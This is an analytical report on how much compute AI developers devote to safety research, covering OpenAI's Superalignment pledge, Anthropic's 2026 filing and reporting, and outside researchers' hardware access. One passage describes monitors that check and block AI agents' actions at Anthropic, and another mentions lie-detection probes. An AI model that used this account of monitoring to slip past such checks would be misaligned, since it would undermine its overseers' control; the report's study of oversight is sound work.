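OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more between reviews could ask for extra GPU time, called "flex" compute. About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that the team's budget never came close to 20 percent of the July 2023 compute, and that OpenAI's leadership routinely refused the team's flex requests. They said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that others, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer,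 took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, who sat on OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. Altman returned, but Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the one member with enough influence to get it compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

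The team did publish some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, the problem that Anthropic's agents later worked on. One source said that the lack of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas. In May 2024 both leaders left. OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

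All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and the article gives no chip counts. But the sources agreed on the main point, so the team probably didn't get 20 percent in its first year. That doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise under the other schedules, since most of the compute could have come in the fourth year. Late delivery would have suited the plan, because the team had to build its automated researcher before running it at scale. But the refused requests suggest that the team could already have used more chips.

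### From one problem to all safety work

In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman asking whether OpenAI would keep the pledge, what steps it would take to do so and, if it didn't intend to keep it, what percentage of its compute it was devoting to safety (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep the pledge, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). He wrote that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman restated the pledge on 1 August, promising "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company" in a post that LatestLY's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Announces Safety Updates* reproduces.

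| Statement | Work covered | Base of the 20 percent | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | Superintelligence alignment | Compute secured by July 2023 | Four years |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | AI safety across the company | Compute secured by July 2023 | Several years |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | Safety efforts across the company | "The computing resources" | Not given |

OpenAI's point about the team is reasonable, since the 2023 text mentioned contributions from many others. The change from superintelligence alignment to safety in general is harder to defend, because it would let the company count the work on current products that Sutskever and Leike had listed separately. A safety update from OpenAI (2024), published the same day as Kahn's article, described safety work as having always happened across the company.

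Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of the roughly 30 staff who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people, remained.

### One to two percent

In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that four people who had worked on the team or closely with it estimated its share of the company's compute at between 1 and 2 percent. One researcher said most of this was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips". When Leike complained, Murati told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the reporters that the promise had been an effective way to retain staff. thezvi's newsletter post *OpenAI #16* quotes this passage.

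The New Yorker's figure fits Kahn's account, but the two may not be independent, because some of the same people could have spoken to both publications. The figure is a share of OpenAI's growing compute, while the pledge was a share of the fixed July 2023 stock. If OpenAI's compute grew throughout at the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2024, about 3.7-fold a year, it roughly tripled between July 2023 and May 2024. Averaged over those ten months, 1 to 2 percent of the growing total equals about 2 to 4 percent of the July 2023 stock. That is far below 20 percent a year and somewhat below 5 percent a year, but enough to satisfy the schedule that left most of the compute for the fourth year.

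### What older chips can do

Neither report names the chips in the oldest cluster. OpenAI's purchases in those years make the A100, the GPU before the H100, a reasonable guess. NVIDIA's specifications for the two differ as follows:

| | A100 | H100 | H100 ÷ A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 40 or 80 GB | 80 GB | 1 to 2 |
| Memory bandwidth (80 GB versions) | 2.04 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 1.6 |
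| Links between GPUs in a server | 600 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1.5 |
| Usual links to other servers, per GPU | 25 GB/s | 50 GB/s | 2 |
| 16-bit peak (trillion FLOPs a second) | 312 | 989 | 3.2 |
| Break-even tokens, 16-bit | 153 | 295 | 1.9 |

An A100 has less than a third of an H100's arithmetic speed but about three fifths of its bandwidth, so older chips slow compute-bound research the most. Training the SAEs for Llama 3.1 405B would take about 42 days on 1,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed, and about 132 days on 1,000 A100s at the same utilisation. Pretraining a model on filtered text, as in *Deep Ignorance*, would slow down by a similar factor. The slowdown would be larger for work in 8-bit floating-point numbers, which the H100 processes at twice its 16-bit speed and the A100 doesn't support.

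Experiments that mostly generate text slow down less on A100s. The 30,000 tests for rare misbehaviour described in the previous section take about 60 hours of H100 time and would take about 100 hours on A100s. For small models answering one prompt at a time, the difference can shrink to about 20 percent, as Chen found with short contexts.

Memory capacity matters most to researchers who want to study the largest models. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model, stored as 2-byte numbers, fit on two H100s but need four of the 40-gigabyte A100s. Fully fine-tuning a model the size of Beam would take 176 A100s instead of 88 H100s, before counting gradients and activations. The A100s would have to exchange data across 22 servers instead of 11, over links half as fast.

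A laboratory can therefore reduce a team's share of compute without changing the number of chips the team has. Suppose a team has 2 percent of a company's GPUs, all A100s, and everyone else has H100s. The team then has 1.2 percent of the company's memory bandwidth and only 0.6 percent of its arithmetic. Giving safety researchers older chips can be reasonable, because a laboratory gets more from its hardware if it runs memory-bound tests on A100s and saves the newer chips for training. But a team with mostly old chips can't save newer ones for its own training experiments.

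The New Yorker also reported that the team's researchers believed OpenAI was reserving better hardware for profitable work. OpenAI disputes this. More recently, the company's chief financial officer wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) that it trains frontier models on premium hardware and serves high-volume workloads on lower-cost infrastructure. This confirms that OpenAI assigns chips by quality, though by Friar's account the best ones go to capability training rather than everyday customer traffic. Friar doesn't mention safety research.

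### A fixed stock in a growing company

Had OpenAI delivered the full 20 percent every year, it would still have become a small part of the company's compute. If the total grows by a factor of g after the pledge, the old 20 percent becomes

share of the new total = 20 percent ÷ g

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. The pledged compute, roughly 20,600 H100s, would be about 1.2 percent of that total. Twenty percent of it would be about 350,000 H100s.

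The calculation uses OpenAI's stock of compute at the end of 2023 because Epoch AI has no figure for July. If OpenAI had half as much compute in July, the share would fall to 0.6 percent. The share would be higher if the pledge also covered chips that OpenAI had contracted for but not received, and it would be 0.3 percent on the schedule of 5 percent a year. The calculation also assumes that the 2023 chips were still running two years later. This is plausible because OpenAI rents most of its compute on long contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

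The pledged share also depends on how compute is measured. Epoch AI converts chips into H100s by their peak 8-bit arithmetic, and its uncertainty about the 2025 total gives a range of 0.9 to 1.6 percent. Friar instead gives the company's power capacity, which rose 9.5-fold, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts. By that measure, the pledged share would be 2.1 percent. Power grew more slowly than arithmetic because newer chips do more operations per watt.

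These figures are all shares of total compute. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training in 2025, so 1.2 percent of the total would be about 2.4 percent of research and training compute.

A company can plan for a fixed amount of compute without knowing how fast the company will grow, and it doesn't have to assign chips to a small team that can't use them. For a team of 25, the pledge already meant over 800 H100s per person. However, Sutskever and Leike justified the pledge by citing the danger of far more capable systems, which OpenAI would use much of its additional compute to build. Anyone drafting a binding minimum share would have to decide whether the amount should grow with the company.

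### A different 20 percent

OpenAI's later statements about safety deal more with teams and procedures than with compute. Its *Update on safety and security practices* describes a reorganisation of its research, safety and policy teams and a new framework for approving model launches. Altman told The New Yorker that the company would still "run safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". When the magazine asked to interview researchers working on existential safety (preventing human extinction or a similar catastrophe), an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing," Tech Brew reports.

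After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave a figure of roughly 20 percent for its monitors. That figure is a share of the monitored inference only and leaves out all other safety work, so it can't show whether the company has kept its pledge. Kwon's letter and Altman's post don't contain a measured share either.

If running monitors counts as a safety effort, however, monitoring alone could fulfil the company-wide version of the pledge, without any experiments on superintelligence alignment. If monitors use 20 percent as much compute as the inference they check, and that inference takes up 6 percent of OpenAI's compute, the monitors would use about 1.2 percent, as much as the entire pledge amounted to by the end of 2025. The pledge's four years end in July 2027. To check the result, outsiders would need to know how many chip-hours OpenAI spent, on which generations of chips, and what work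 it counted as safety.

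## What Anthropic's 2026 accounts show about the division of compute

Anthropic has published more than OpenAI about where its compute goes. On 26 October 2026 it filed an S-1, the registration statement that the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires before a company sells shares to the public. A company is legally liable for false statements in an S-1, so it is better evidence than a blog post. The accounts run to 30 June and include Anthropic's first operating profit, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Anthropic's figure for safety research comes from a separate post a month earlier and covers a single week.

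### At most 27 percent for paying customers

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Its cost of revenue, which is mainly the cost of running Claude for paying customers, was $2.38 billion, equal to 26.6 percent of that amount. This is an upper limit on the share of the spending that went to running Claude for paying customers, because companies usually include some other expenses in cost of revenue, such as customer support.

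The other $6.57 billion includes the cost of serving people who use Claude for free, which Tom's Hardware estimates at no more than $640 million. That leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Internal use is hard to classify because it includes both agents that write code for training runs, which is capability research, and agents that help the sales department, which isn't research.

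| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion | 14 times |
| All compute and infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion | 3.8 times |
| Paying customers, at most | $1.02 billion (44%) | $2.38 billion (27%) | 2.3 times |
| Free users, at most | $0.12 billion (5%) | $0.64 billion (7%) | 5.4 times |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion (51%) | $5.93 billion (66%) | 4.9 times |

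About 71 percent of the added spending went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold while it spent 2.3 times as much on serving paying customers, so each dollar spent serving them brought in about six times as much revenue as a year earlier.

These are shares of spending, and serving's share of the arithmetic could be much smaller because serving is largely decode. If serving reached 5 percent of peak and everything else averaged 15 percent, paying customers would account for about 11 percent of the FLOPs. The real utilisation is unknown, and some research also relies heavily on decode, including reinforcement learning and work by agents.

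### Six percent in one July week

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports the share of its research compute that went to safety and proposes three measurements that laboratories could publish: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company allocates its compute. In the week from 13 to 20 July, about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development went to safety work, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Within AI-driven research and development, the share was about 12 percent.

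If the AI-driven work is part of the total, it used at most half of the research compute, because otherwise its safety work alone would exceed 6 percent of the total. If it used a quarter, the safety share of the remaining three quarters would be 4 percent. One possible reason for the difference is that large training runs use a lot of compute with little work by agents, which would lower the safety share outside the AI-driven part.

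The 6 percent figure relies on best-effort labels for one week, according to Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), an economic analysis of how to pay for safety work. Anthropic calls its estimates conservative, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The company also says compute is an imperfect measure of investment in safety, because some safety research depends more on human expertise. Safety's share of staff could therefore be larger than its share of compute.

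A single week is a short sample, because a laboratory's safety share can change when it starts or finishes a big training run, even if its safety research stays the same. If safety experiments use 6 units out of 100 and a 30-unit training run ends, the share rises to 8.6 percent until the laboratory reassigns those chips to other research. Anthropic expects its figures to shift if the industry agrees to slow down. It plans to let outside evaluators working inside the company monitor such measurements, which would add a check that the July labels lacked.

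### From a percentage to a sum of money

Six percent of the $5.93 billion is about $356 million for the half-year, or 4 percent of all Anthropic's compute spending. This estimate assumes that the July week, which came after the half-year ended, was typical of those six months. It also assumes that safety work costs as much per unit of compute as the rest, and that nearly all the $5.93 billion paid for research and development. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

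| Assumption | Safety compute, half-year | Share of all compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| 6% of $5.93 billion | $356 million | 4.0% |
| Free users cost almost nothing, so the base is $6.57 billion | $394 million | 4.4% |
| A quarter of the $5.93 billion was internal use outside research | $267 million | 3.0% |
| Safety work used chips that cost half as much per unit | $183 million | 2.0% |

The last row is hypothetical, but the reports that OpenAI gave its Superalignment team old chips show why the price per unit matters. Anthropic uses four families of chips, from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD, and Tom's Hardware says that the filing doesn't show how much of each the company has. With chips this varied, shares of chip-hours, peak FLOPs and dollars can differ considerably.

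At $2 an hour, $356 million would rent about 41,000 H100s for the half-year, roughly twice the stock OpenAI's 2023 pledge covered on its most generous reading. It would also pay for about 300,000 searches like those Anthropic's alignment agents ran in August, at $1,185 each. Small experiments on known failures are therefore unlikely to run short of compute at Anthropic. Testing for rare failures or pretraining a frontier-sized model for safety purposes would use up the money much faster.

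Press coverage has sometimes changed the meaning of the percentage. Ghaffary's Bloomberg article, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reports that 6 to 12 percent of Anthropic's computing resources went to safety monitoring. Taken literally, that share of all compute would be $540 million to $1.07 billion for the half-year. The article also refers only to monitoring, which is one kind of safety work.

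### One pool, and customers waiting

According to Gan, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" divided among research, model development, customers and internal use. It plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". What Anthropic paid for chips is therefore much easier to calculate than how much compute each kind of research used, which helps explain why the safety figure depends on labels.

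The filing also says that customers have consistently wanted more compute than Anthropic had available, so any chip used for research could have earned revenue instead. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned $6.84 of revenue for each dollar it spent on serving customers, up from $1.14 a year earlier. At the 2026 rate, the estimated $356 million of safety compute could have earned about $2.4 billion if used to serve customers. The true figure is probably lower, because the additional customers might pay less than average and Anthropic gives part of its revenue to companies that resell Claude. Still, Anthropic clearly forgoes more revenue per dollar of research compute than it did a year earlier, for both safety and capability research.

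Anthropic nevertheless kept most of its compute away from customers. Gan infers that it values a unit of compute more for research than for the revenue it would earn from serving customers. The filing supports this inference, since it describes Anthropic as "first and foremost a research lab" and says its strategy prioritizes frontier research. Better models also bring in future revenue, so a company could make the same choice for purely commercial reasons. The inference covers research as a whole, so it doesn't show how much Anthropic values safety research compared with capability research.

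Moving chips between uses can also be difficult. As Gan points out, the filing warns that some of Anthropic's leased or dedicated infrastructure may suit its needs poorly if they change. For example, chips designed for serving could be awkward to use for experiments that need gradients. Even with a shared budget, a safety researcher may not be able to get the right hardware.

Anthropic buys most of its compute 12 to 18 months before using it, so in the short run more compute for one purpose means less for another. Over several years the total will grow much larger. Tom's Hardware counts about $800 billion in contracts and estimates that the five largest would cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver. If 66 percent of that annual sum still went to research, and 6 percent of the research share to safety, safety compute would cost about $4.1 billion a year. If safety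 spending instead stayed at its estimated 2026 rate of about $0.7 billion a year, its share of research compute would drop to 1 percent.

Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic doesn't disclose how it decides the split between training, research and serving. Ordinary shareholders will have little power to change that split. According to thezvi's newsletter on the filing, one special share gives the founders as a group 50.1 percent of the votes on normal matters. This protects research from investors who would rather sell the compute to customers, but it doesn't guarantee safety researchers any of that compute.

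Measuring compute also misses some of what safety costs a company. The registration statement says that Anthropic has delayed releases and initially limited access to new models so that safety measures could keep pace. A delay can cost a lot of revenue while using very little compute. thezvi argues that in the filing Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety.

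### How OpenAI and others compare

Other large developers haven't published comparable accounts, so most comparisons rely on estimates by Epoch AI. It estimates that most of OpenAI's compute went to experiments in 2024, and that research and training took about half of the total in 2025. Anthropic's share for training, research and internal use was at least 51 percent in the first half of 2025 and at least 66 percent in the first half of 2026. By these figures, Anthropic now uses a smaller share of its compute to serve customers than OpenAI did in 2025. However, the periods differ, and the two sets of figures may treat internal use differently. OpenAI also has many more free users, whose questions count as serving but bring in little money.

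Anthropic's bill for the first half of 2026 would have been enough to rent about 1 million H100s at $2 an hour, compared with the 1.7 million that Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI at the end of 2025. The comparison is rough because big buyers often pay less, newer chips do more arithmetic per dollar, and the bill covers infrastructure besides chips. Gan calculates from the filing that Anthropic's spending rose from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the same quarter of 2026. It therefore doubled about every six months.

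The compute used to train a finished model is a poor guide to a company's research budget. Denain and Wu estimated for Epoch AI that final training runs account for a minority of research and development compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Outsiders can often use the 6-FLOP rule to estimate a final run's compute from the model's size and the amount of training text, but they can't observe the many experiments that led to it.

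This affects any figure that gives safety compute as a share of final training runs. If Anthropic's final runs took 10 percent of its $5.93 billion in research compute, the share in one estimate for OpenAI in 2024, they cost about $590 million. Safety compute of $356 million would then equal 60 percent of the spending on final runs, but only 6 percent of research compute and 4 percent of all compute. A company could accurately report the 60 percent figure to make its safety spending look larger.

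### What counts as safety

Deciding what belongs in the numerator is harder. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a detailed system of compute reporting to verify an agreed slowdown. Each company would log every workload's GPU-hours, user, chip type, code and data. It would convert the hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents, then classify each workload with the help of AI and human reviewers. An outside auditor would check the result.

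Dean and Larsen mainly distinguish capability work from everything else, and they count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also improves safety. A company that labels projects by their main purpose could get a very different total. For example, hallucination is one of the ten alignment failures that Anthropic's agents worked on, but training a model to stop inventing facts also makes it more useful and easier to sell. If half of the work behind Anthropic's 6 percent also improved capabilities, the share would fall to 3 percent under a strict reading of Dean and Larsen's rule.

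Dean and Larsen are strict because, under a looser rule, a company that had to limit capability research could easily relabel some of it as safety. They admit that the boundary is hard to define and has many edge cases. To make relabelling riskier, they suggest that each report describe about 30 projects from outside the capability category, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used.

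The safety share also depends on whether monitoring agents counts as safety research. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and that a monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out. That month the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviews agents' work afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people see about 50. If Anthropic's monitors needed 20 percent as much compute as the agents they check, as OpenAI says its own do, and the agents used a fifth of research compute, monitoring would use 4 percent of it. Including that 4 percent could make most of the difference between a safety share of 2 percent and one of 6 percent.

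The example disclosure from Dean and Larsen avoids this by giving monitors their own category. The figures are invented, but they show how much the choice of categories matters:

| Use in the example | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer conversations that later serve as training material | 2% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
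| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle chips | 7% |

If all the other research is safety research, safety's share is 4 percent of total compute and 5.9 percent of research compute. Adding the classifiers to both safety compute and research compute raises the second figure to 11 percent. Serving isn't always separate from capability research either, since a small category covers customer conversations that become training material for the next model.

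Even careful auditing might not be precise enough to measure a small safety share. Dean and Larsen think extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent when a company has strong reasons to mislead. If that means 6 percent of all compute, the error would be larger than the entire safety share in their example, which is 4 percent. These audits could detect a fall in capability research from two thirds of compute to a fifth, as Dean and Larsen's pacing proposal envisages, much more reliably than a rise in safety research from 4 to 6 percent.

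### Why counting papers doesn't help much

The share of papers about safety is a poor substitute for missing compute figures, because a paper counts once however much compute it took. *Deep Ignorance*, a study that pretrained models on filtered text, used about 15,600 chip-hours, while the training run in Reflection's report on Beam used 3.2 million. If these were a laboratory's only two publications, safety would account for half of its papers, 0.5 percent of its chip-hours and about 0.9 percent of its FLOPs.

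Safety work is likely to make up a larger share of the research that frontier laboratories publish than of the research they do. Publishing a better training method helps a company's competitors, whereas a paper on detecting deception gives away less and may improve the company's reputation. Companies may also keep a safety result private if it would help people get around a safeguard, which would reduce safety's share of published work.

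A team can also publish as many papers as before while lacking the compute for its most important plans. OpenAI's Superalignment team kept publishing while, according to people close to it, the company refused its requests for chips. Automation could further weaken the link between paper counts and compute. Anthropic's August study took 1,601 attempts by agents and produced one paper, while another group might publish several papers based on a handful of experiments.

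Paper counts are still useful for tracking which topics researchers work on, and a sudden drop in one company's safety papers would be worth investigating. The company might have moved chips to other work, but it could equally have lost researchers or become more secretive.

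## Safety research outside the frontier laboratories

Researchers at universities, charities and government institutes also study the safety of large models, but they have far fewer chips than a frontier laboratory. They can download open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and run them on their own hardware. Memory capacity is often the first obstacle, because a few chips could do the arithmetic for many experiments but don't have enough memory to hold the model.

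### What fits on one server

A common server for AI research has eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, or 640 gigabytes in total. A model with 1 trillion parameters needs 1,000 gigabytes at one byte per weight, not counting activations. Mistral Large 4, a model of about this size in NVIDIA's *Models* catalogue, uses only 52 billion parameters for each token. At 40 percent of peak, one H100 could do the arithmetic for a 1,000-token prompt in about a quarter of a second, but storing the weights takes 13 H100s.

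The table shows how many 80-gigabyte chips it takes to hold models of different sizes. The last row uses Beam's training recipe of 14 bytes per parameter and adds 2 bytes for gradients.

| Use | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion | 405 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run with 4-bit weights | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Run with 8-bit weights | 1 | 1 | 6 | 13 |
| Run with 16-bit weights | 1 | 2 | 11 | 25 |
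| Fine-tune all 16-bit weights | 2 | 14 | 81 | 200 |

Even the largest of these models fits on one server if its weights are stored in few enough bits. According to the University of Nebraska–Lincoln College of Engineering, the National Research Platform, a shared American computing network, runs the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.6 on eight 80-gigabyte A100s. The weights would not fit at 8 bits each, so the platform probably stores them in about 4. Rounding weights this heavily changes the activations slightly, which matters more to someone studying a model's internals than to someone who only wants answers. Eight B200s have 1,440 gigabytes of memory and can hold the model in 8 bits, but the HBM shortage makes such servers expensive.

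Reading activations takes little extra memory, but computing gradients takes more because the backward pass needs activations from every layer. In a model with 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, the inputs to all the layers take 1.3 megabytes per token in 16-bit numbers. If the software stores only these inputs and recomputes everything else, a 1,000-token prompt needs about 1.3 gigabytes and a 100,000-token prompt needs about 131 gigabytes.

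Most outside researchers have far too little hardware for full fine-tuning, which would take 25 servers for a trillion-parameter model. A common substitute is LoRA, which freezes the model and trains pairs of narrow matrices added beside some of its existing ones. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that trains only about 65,000 added parameters on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. These parameters, with their gradients and optimiser data, take up about a megabyte, but the chips still have to hold the frozen model.

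An experiment on a very large model can take little chip time and still require many chips. *vLLM-Lens* describes a recent open-source tool from the UK government that reads and changes a model's activations while it runs under vLLM, a popular program for serving models. Its developers tested three lie-detection probes on 371 samples. With the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, the test took 4 minutes and 26 seconds on 16 H100s, or 1.2 chip-hours, which would cost about $3.50 at $3 per chip-hour. At the same efficiency, two H100s could do the arithmetic in 35 minutes, but they don't have enough memory to hold the model.

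Spreading a model over several servers also takes engineering work. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that researchers then have to adapt their experiment code to how the software splits the model. When *vLLM-Lens* came out, its developers knew of no other tool that supported all the usual ways of splitting a model.

### Text without activations

Researchers can avoid the memory problem by paying a company to run the model, but they then get only its text. According to *The Fabric*, a page from the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American research service, users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can't observe or alter the internal computation. Text is enough to test whether a model refuses dangerous requests or misbehaves as an agent, but probes, SAEs and circuit tracing need activations, and some of these methods also need gradients.

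Companies have several reasons to withhold activations. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues mention that vendors may want to keep their weights secret for business or safety reasons, and activations can reveal weights. Someone who knows the inputs and outputs of a matrix 8,192 numbers wide for 8,192 sufficiently different tokens can solve for the whole matrix, apart from rounding errors. Activations also take up far more space than text. In the 80-layer example, one list per layer for a 500-token answer comes to about 655 megabytes, while the text takes a few kilobytes. Ordinary serving software returns only text because customers rarely want anything else.

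Some public services let researchers use open models without their own GPUs, but they also don't provide activations. The National Research Platform offers open models free through a chat page and an API, which lets a researcher's own software send prompts. In October 2026, the *Inference Service Overview* from Jetstream, an American research cloud, listed four open models on similar terms.

Free services also limit how much one person can use them. According to UW-Madison Data Science, the National Research Platform allows two simultaneous requests for the trillion-parameter Kimi model and 16 for gpt-oss-120B. If each request produced 50 tokens a second, the 30,000 tests for rare misbehaviour from the earlier example would take about 35 days on Kimi and a little over four on gpt-oss-120B.

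### One loaded model for many researchers

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) gives outside researchers access to the internals of large open models that it keeps loaded. Northeastern University developed it with the operators of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and the US National Science Foundation funds it. Researchers use it through nnsight, a free software library. The hosted service requires a US affiliation or collaborator, but anyone can run nnsight on their own hardware.

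A typical experiment is activation patching, in which a researcher copies activations from one prompt into another to see what they control. An example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues uses one prompt about which city the Colosseum is in and another about the Louvre. Copying the sixth layer's activations for "Colosseum" into the matching place in the Louvre prompt makes the model output "Rome" instead of "Paris".

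When a researcher writes an intervention in nnsight, the software records the instructions as an intervention graph instead of running them immediately. The graph lists which values to read from the model, what to calculate from them and where to put the results. nnsight then sends the graph to NDIF, which passes it to every GPU that holds part of the model. As the model runs, the software pauses at each chosen point, carries out the instructions for that point and continues. It returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving. An intervention can't use a later layer's activations to change an earlier layer in the same pass, because the model hasn't computed them yet.

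Running the experiment on the server that hosts the model avoids large data transfers. For 32 prompts of 20 tokens each, one list of activations per layer in the 80-layer example comes to about 840 megabytes. Sending this would take 14 seconds at 60 megabytes a second, the connection speed in one of the tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues. NDIF's server can instead calculate the effect of a patch and return a single number per prompt.

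Researchers can also compute gradients and train probes or LoRA matrices this way. They can't permanently change the shared model, so one person's experiment doesn't affect the next. By contrast, Garçon, an internal Anthropic system for studying large models, lets researchers run any code they like. This makes it unsafe for several people to share a model, so each needs a separate copy, which uses more memory.

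NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as "hot". It lists the 405-billion-parameter version and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 as "warm", which presumably means they take longer to become available. The hardware is one server with eight H200s and six servers with four A40s each. The A40 is an older GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory. The H200s have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, which is enough for Llama 405B at 16-bit precision (810 gigabytes) or DeepSeek R1 at 8-bit precision (671 gigabytes), but not both at once.

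Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on 32 prompts, both on a server with four H100s and through NDIF:

| | On the researcher's own server | Through NDIF |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 s | 0.5 s |
| One experiment on it | 0.33 s | 1.00 s |
| Preparing Llama 3.1 70B | 43.6 s | 0.7 s |
| One experiment on it | 1.99 s | 2.37 s |

An experiment on the 8-billion-parameter model takes three times as long through the remote service, but one on the 70-billion-parameter model takes only 19 percent longer. The service also saves researchers the wait for the model to load, so using their own server would be faster overall only after about eight experiments on the smaller model, or a little over a hundred on the larger one.

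These times don't include waiting for other users. In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tested, requests for the same model ran one after another, each with its own forward pass. In tests with up to 100 simulated users, the median response time grew roughly in proportion to the number of users. Users therefore shared the memory that held the weights, but the hardware read the weights separately for each request, whereas a batched chat service reads them once for several requests. The team planned to combine several users' requests in one pass, which would raise data reuse.

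NDIF covers only open models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer the same kind of access to closed models, because researchers would submit experiments without receiving the weights. Companies would still have to restrict which activations users could save, because users might otherwise be able to reconstruct parts of the model.

### Public and donated compute

Governments and companies also give outside researchers compute directly. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, does this through a fund called the Alignment Project. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (February 2026) puts the fund at £27 million and reports a first round of grants to 60 projects in eight countries. The projects also get access to compute, but the department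 doesn't say how much. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, so some of this outside research depends on companies whose models it may examine.

If the first 60 projects received the whole fund, they would average £450,000 each. A project that spent all of that on chips at $3 an hour would get about 200,000 H100-hours, the equivalent of 23 chips for a year. That is enough to train SAEs on every layer of DeepSeek-V3 (97,000 H100-hours by the earlier estimate), but not on every layer of Llama 3.1 405B. The real amounts are probably much smaller, because most projects also have to pay staff and a second round of grants was due in the summer.

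In October 2026 NVIDIA pledged computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Most of it will go to the wider UK research community, and some to groups at Oxford, University College London and Imperial College London. British cloud companies will supply the chips. NVIDIA had not settled the providers, the type of hardware or the commercial terms when it announced the donation.

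The number of chips the pledge will provide depends on the rental price:

chips running all year = $50 million ÷ (price per chip-hour × 8,760 hours)

NVIDIA gives no hourly price, so the $3 in the middle row below is an assumption. It falls between the $2 used in earlier estimates and the $3.50 that Chen cited for an H100 in May 2026. The last column compares the result with Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute in December 2025, about 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

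| Price per H100-hour | H100s running all year | Compared with Anthropic's total |
|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | 2,850 | 0.24% |
| $3.00 | 1,900 | 0.16% |
| $3.50 | 1,630 | 0.14% |

Anthropic uses most of its compute for work other than safety research, so its spending on safety compute is a fairer comparison for NVIDIA's pledge. The estimates from Anthropic's accounts are $183 million to $394 million for half a year. NVIDIA's $50 million a year is 6 to 14 percent of that spending at an annual rate, and this comparison doesn't depend on the price of an H100-hour. As with OpenAI's fixed pledge, the percentage will fall if Anthropic's compute budget keeps growing.

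The donation is still substantial for outside researchers. If 60 projects shared 1,900 H100s equally, each would have about 32 chips with a combined 2.5 terabytes of memory, enough to run a trillion-parameter model at 16-bit precision but not to fine-tune all of its parameters. However, the donation is reserved for work on agents, including research that uses NVIDIA's security software, so a team studying how a model represents deception might not qualify.

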